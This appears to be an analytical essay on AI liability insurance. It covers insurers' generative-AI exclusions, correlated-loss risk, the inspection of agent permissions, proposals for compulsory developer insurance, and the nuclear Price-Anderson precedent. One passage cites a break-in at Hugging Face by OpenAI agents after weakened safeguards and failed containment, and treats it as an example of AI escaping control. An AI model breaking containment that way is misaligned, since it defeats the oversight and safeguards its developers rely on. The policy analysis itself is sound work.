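Riedenstein (2025) reports in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators in late 2025 for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over how far such wording reaches.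 If an engineer uses a chatbot while designing a ladder that later collapses and injures someone, the insurer and the manufacturer may disagree about whether the injury arose out of AI.

These forms apply to general liability policies. Leaked data and bad professional advice usually fall under other policies, though *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading to professional cover too. Trout and colleagues report that regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed. But an insurer can file a form and never use it. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), a lawyer said in July that it would become clear how widely insurers use the forms only as clients renewed their policies. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*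 (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI.

Riedenstein argues that exclusions will push companies towards safer AI. The buyer's formula supports this. Suppose a company has a 2% yearly chance of a $1 million AI loss, and a $6,000 monitoring tool would halve it. If a silent policy pays everything above the first $50,000, the tool saves the company only $500 a year on average. If the insurer excludes AI losses, the tool saves $10,000 a year, so the company has a reason to buy it.

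The company has to notice the exclusion first, and both Lucas and Kenneally say that many companies don't know what cover they have lost. A company with $200,000 in assets would still value the tool at only $2,000, because it couldn't pay for losses beyond its assets. Others may use less AI or buy the cover back from another insurer, which Munich Re's head of AI insurance calls "repurchase demand". Riedenstein's evidence is mostly consultants' advice to keep humans in control of important decisions and get independent testing, which is weaker evidence than sales would be.

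### What an underwriter needs

The factory mutuals had records of hundreds of fires, which rarely struck many mills at once, and their inspectors could see whether a mill had sprinklers. AI insurers have fewer records of losses, are more likely to face many claims at once, and find it harder to check a customer's safeguards.

Insurers have trouble building loss records for AI because companies settle many disputes privately and an agent can go on producing plausible wrong answers without anyone noticing. The records also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, if a claim takes a year to settle, agents can handle tasks eight times as long by the time the insurer learns from it.

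Tests can replace some of the missing records. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout points out that an insurer can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. Insurers already know what lawsuits over copyright or leaked data cost. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating likely losses from records of what agents do. But a system can pass its tests and fail later when conditions change. One of Buckley's panellists cited the property company Zillow, whose house-pricing algorithm worked in testing and then lost $300 million in the market.

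Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the clients rely on one AI model, and losses can come only from a defect that hits them all at once, the insurer will on average pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Its average yearly payout is the same, but it needs far more capital to cover the bad year.

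AI is closer to the second case than mill fires were. Trout and colleagues say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the market for models that businesses build on. They suggest that insurers exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model. The insurer would then need detailed logs to show whether the model or the client's own software was to blame, and many clients may not keep them.

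An auditor can check some AI safeguards almost as easily as a fire inspector could check for sprinklers. One rule of thumb is that an agent should never be able to read untrusted messages, see private data and act on the outside world all at once. An inspector can verify this from the agent's permissions. But the client can change those permissions the next day, whereas a mill owner was unlikely to remove the sprinklers. Insurers would therefore need continuous monitoring, and Trout and colleagues suggest getting the data from model providers.

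Partnership on AI concludes that insurance is "not a ready-made lever" for getting companies to buy independent testing. Insurers need reliable tests and standards before they can reward clients for meeting them, and the testing industry is still developing both. Partnership on AI expects insurance and testing to help each other grow eventually, but mainly for risks that involve legal liability. The factory mutuals also lacked reliable tests and standards, and paid their own engineers to test sprinkler heads. Armilla and AIUC are now trying to do the same for AI.

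### Do insurers reduce harm?

Full insurance also weakens a company's incentive to prevent accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers reduce harm only if their inspections, discounts and refusals of coverage outweigh this effect. Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders. When a product hurts its own buyers, the fear of losing customers already gives its maker a reason to take care.

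Trout and colleagues give several cases in which insurers seem to have helped.

| Risk | What insurers did | What happened | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car crashes | Funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which publishes crash ratings | Risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in 2010–2016 models than in 1995–1999 models | Federal safety standards |
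| Anaesthesia | Pooled claims records and cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted the resulting advice | Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s | Better drugs and equipment |
| Factory work | Sent inspectors and safety engineers | Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945 | Laws that made employers liable and required insurance |

The anaesthesia case is the most encouraging for a market without mandates, because doctors followed the advice in return for lower premiums. The record of factory insurers is much weaker evidence, because the law had created both the liability and the demand for insurance.

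Cyber insurance is the closest comparison to AI insurance, and its record is mixed. Premiums have reached about $16 billion a year worldwide, mostly without laws requiring businesses to buy coverage. Insurers eventually made clients use safeguards such as multi-factor authentication. In a German survey, losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. But insured businesses may have been more careful to begin with, partly because insurers turn away careless ones.

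Lukasz Szpruch of the University of Edinburgh told Buckley's panel that cyber insurers had often relied on superficial questionnaires, because companies chose whichever insurer asked the fewest questions. The factory mutuals faced less of this pressure because the mill owners who had to accept the inspections also owned the insurer. Szpruch added that cyber insurers often sent lawyers to an incident before technical staff. Trout reports that those lawyers sometimes stopped investigators from sharing findings even with the company that had been hacked, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Withholding the findings lowered the insurer's bill but made it harder for the company to prevent the next attack.

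### How far voluntary cover can reach

Companies have reason to insure against harms they would otherwise pay for. Insurers will sell that cover if a claim is small enough for them to pay and unlikely to come at the same time as thousands of others.

| Harm | Does the company have reason to insure? | What limits the cover |
|---|---|---|
| Its agent deletes its own database | Yes | Few sellers and low limits |
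| Its chatbot gives a customer costly false advice | Yes, if courts would make it pay | Few sellers and low limits |
| A fault in one AI model disrupts thousands of businesses | Yes | Insurers want to exclude it, because the claims would arrive together |
| Its AI model helps a terrorist start a pandemic | Hardly any | The loss would exceed the developer's assets and private insurers' capital |
| AI harms society in ways nobody can sue over | No | There is no claim to insure |

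Trout and colleagues think large companies could buy billions of dollars of AI insurance by 2030 if insurers shared data and agreed on standards. That forecast comes partly from people who hope to sell the insurance. Even so, Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for disasters costing up to about $50 billion and virtually none above that.

### Weil's case for compulsory insurance

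Weil wants the law to make the developers of the most advanced AI systems carry liability insurance. Buyers of advanced AI, unlike buyers of toasters, put too little pressure on the makers because much of the harm would fall on outsiders. From there the argument has three steps:

1. A liability insurer loses money if it misjudges a developer, so it has reason to assess the risk accurately, keep watching the developer and demand fixes.
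2. Developers are judgment-proof for the largest losses, so they have little reason to buy cover for them.
3. The law should therefore set a minimum amount of cover. Officials would check that insurers were solvent, and the insurers would judge the AI.

Weil says that an amendment to the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would require licensed verifiers, could add the insurance requirement.

The first step depends on insurers reducing harm rather than legal bills, and the cyber cases cast doubt on whether they do. Trout (2025) and Weil both accept that insurers reduce harm better under some laws than others. Trout favours strict liability for AI catastrophes, because lawyers would then gain less from hiding evidence of carelessness.

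The second step may be right about demand, but insurers may not supply enough cover. According to Trout's 2026 essay, OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough, because insurers are reluctant to cover multibillion-dollar lawsuits, even over harms much smaller than the catastrophes experts fear. A law requiring developers to buy cover doesn't oblige insurers to sell it. Developers might turn to a "captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures, which large companies such as Google and Microsoft already use. A captive pays claims with its owner's money, so it adds no outside check. Trout would bar developers from meeting a mandate this way.

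Weil replies that a developer that can't afford insurance should slow down or change direction. That aim is defensible, but if no insurer will sell a policy at any price, requiring insurance becomes a ban on the largest developers, which lawmakers could pass directly if they wanted one.

A second objection is that insurers can't price a risk with no history. Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had loss records. They can charge more when the evidence is thin, so a developer would save money by letting outsiders examine its models. In response to the related worry about rapid change, Weil notes that commercial liability policies last a year and cover all of a company's operations. A major new training run, or a decision to release a model's weights, would prompt a fresh assessment. These answers seem persuasive for common losses, such as a data leak,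 because the insurer would soon learn from its claims if it had charged too little.

Weil concedes that insurance doesn't work for extreme catastrophes, because the insurer, like the developer, would be unable to pay the full damages. Suppose a developer's model has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. A $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $500 million a year but the insurer's expected payouts by only $500,000, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

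Weil proposes four additions for these cases. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. All the leading developers would share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them caused. The government would cover losses beyond what private insurers could pay. Courts would award heavy punitive damages after near misses, so that a developer paid for having risked a catastrophe.

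Weil also argues that many precautions against ordinary losses reduce catastrophic risk. Weakened safeguards and failed containment led to the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and Weil expects the worst accidents to involve the same failures. This is plausible for AI that escapes its developer's control, but less convincing for a model that teaches someone to make a biological weapon. Filters that block such instructions would do little to reduce everyday claims, so an insurer would gain little by demanding them.

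### The nuclear precedent

American electric companies wouldn't invest in nuclear plants while a single accident could ruin them, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what they could owe and required them to show that they could pay up to the limit. Private insurers now cover roughly the first $500 million of harm to the public. All reactor operators together must cover about the next $13 billion, whichever plant has the accident. Trout and colleagues describe the government as covering a third layer above that.

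Insurers priced the risk of nuclear accidents fairly well with almost no data. In the 1970s they estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time estimated one per 20,000 years.

Nuclear plant owners insure their own property partly through a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, explains that the mutual's members must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The institute inspects members' plants. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive lost the job. Plants that do well in inspections get discounts on their premiums.

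Serious incidents at American plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, but only part of the decline can be credited to insurance, because a federal agency with the power to shut plants down was also inspecting them. The mutual covers its members' own property, which they had reason to insure anyway, but Congress had to pass a law to get the public's losses covered.

AI developers could form a similar mutual without a new law. Trout recommends that they do, and argues that American insurers' partial exemption from antitrust law would protect the mutual as long as it didn't arbitrarily exclude a rival. But a careful developer might not want to share a reckless one's losses, and there are few developers to share them. A mutual might also be unable to cover a catastrophe. The pandemic that began in 2020 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than a thousand times what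 the nuclear operators' shared layer would pay.
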